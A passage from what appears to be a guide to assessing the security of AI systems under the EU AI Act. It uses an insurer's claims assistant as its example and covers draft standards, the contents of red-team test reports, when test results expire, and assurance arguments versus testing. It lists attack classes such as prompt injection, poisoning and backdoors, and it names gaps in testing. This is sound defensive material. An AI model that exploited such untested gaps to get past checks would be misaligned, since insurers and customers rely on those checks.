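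CEN and CENELEC intend prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5) directly. A provider following the draft considers the system's circumstances, then its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then chooses measures. The draft has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, on red teaming, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. It also defines prompt injection, which the Act does not name. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another if it documents its justification, so an assessor has to judge that justification too.

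CEN and CENELEC exclude conventional cybersecurity from the draft standard prEN 18282. An ordinary mistake in file permissions exposed the folder containing the insurer's weights, and DeepSeek left its database open through a similarly ordinary mistake. An assessor who used only the draft standard could miss both.

The German public enquiry on the draft ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The catalogue page for CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments are then left for the next version, so the first edition may still contain a known weakness from the draft.

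The standard will remain voluntary after publication. If the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the system of a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, though providers can also show this in other ways. The Commission announced the first such citation of an AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption for EN 18286 covers Article 17, on quality management systems. A certificate for EN 18286 is therefore no evidence that anyone has tested a system's security.

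ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to help organisations recognise, detect and reduce threats that are specific to AI systems. An assessor can use it as a checklist of attacks, but it doesn't set a pass mark. NIST's overlays adapt the controls in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, to particular uses, such as a generative assistant or a single agent. An assessor would check whether the insurer has put the selected controls in place for the AI parts of its system, including the weights and the agent's own account, but would still need to run attack tests.

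### What a usable test report contains

A reader can judge a test result only if she knows what the testers attacked, from which position and for how long.

| Part | Entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of the weights, system instructions and filters; list of tools; date of the retrieval store |
| Scope | The test copy, and permissions on the live system; not the bank or the hosting company |
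| Attacker's access | A claimant's login, plus the weights, the instructions and the filters' scores |
| Effort | Two testers for eight days, and 1,000 automated attempts |
| Failures | The weights in the backup folder, with the steps to reproduce it; the technique that worked in 10 of 20 attempts |
| Not tried | Bribery, tampered chips, instructions hidden in handwritten letters, attacks in languages other than English |

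Reports omit the last row most often, since a supplier has little reason to advertise it. The insurer receives handwritten letters every day, so it needs to know that nobody tested the system with one. Raza and colleagues mark a quality that has no suitable test as "not applicable" instead of giving it a zero. An attack that nobody tried should likewise have its own entry, because readers can mistake a blank for a pass.

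The report should record failed attacks as well as successful ones. Because it contains working attacks, the insurer adds it to the permission table as a seventh asset. Buyers and auditors can get a version without the steps to reproduce each security failure, while the people who repair the system get the full report.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. These events make at least part of it void:

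| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, from the supplier or from fine-tuning | Tests for leaks of training data, backdoors and prompt injection |
| Edited system instructions | Prompt injection, and attempts to get files through the assistant |
| New or changed tool | Integration and system tests, for every attacker who can get text to the model |
| New data source | Checks on who can write to it; poisoning and prompt injection through it |
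| New users or permissions | The affected cells of the permission table, including access that should work |
| Newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the assistant, through every input that could carry it |
| Incident | The test that should have revealed the weakness, after the testers have improved it |

The insurer stores each result with the hashes of the components it depends on, so that it can quickly find out which results have expired. The membership inference result depends on the weights, while the prompt injection result also depends on the instructions, the tools and the filters. If an administrator edits the greeting in the instructions, only the prompt injection result expires.

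The testers rerun the old attacks and then try new ones. The size of a change is a poor guide to how long they need. ETSI recommends treating a *major* update as a new version, but a few sentences in Grok's instructions disrupted many conversations.

A company that uses a model on the supplier's servers may not notice when the model changes. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and numbered versions of their interfaces. The company should ask for both in its contract, and can run the same short set of tests every night to look for unannounced changes.

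Test results also need an expiry date, even if the system does not change, because attacks improve, as they did against Claude Opus 5. Restoring an old approved version has the same problem, because its test results may predate the latest attacks.

### The limits of testing as proof

Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This limit matters even more for security, because attackers look for the cases that testers missed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so a million tests would cover almost none of them.

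Defenders of assurance arguments reply that an evaluator need not rely on tests alone. An assurance argument starts with a precise claim, breaks it down into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence about the design as well as test results. Suppose the insurer claims that no claimant can read another customer's file through the assistant. This is true if three things hold:

1. The database releases a file only if its label matches the customer whom the assistant is serving.
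2. The assistant has no other way to reach another customer's data.
3. The labels are correct.

None of these depends on how the model responds to a prompt, so the 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts no longer matter. A reviewer can check the first by reading the few lines of code behind it. Testers can check the second by looking for other routes, though it also requires that the model has not memorised other people's claims. A clerk can check the third by comparing a sample of labels with the files.

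The reply is only as reliable as its three assumptions. A reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each can be only about 86 per cent sure of all three, if they are independent. Anthropic's test machines were supposed to have no internet connection, and one attempt to open an outside website would have shown that they had one. Tests are therefore most useful when they challenge the argument's assumptions.

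People who write such arguments also tend to believe the conclusion already. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. One of the main criticisms in Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) was that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case, a document of the same kind, had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The insurer can give the argument to someone whose task is to find flaws in it.

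Some claims have no good argument to support them, such as the claim that the assistant will never pay on a forged letter. Whether it does depends on how the model responds to text that nobody has seen yet, so Dijkstra's objection still applies. The insurer can instead make the weaker claim that forged letters cannot cost it more than 5,000 euros a day. This claim depends on a limit in the payment system, which a reviewer can read and a tester can try to exceed.
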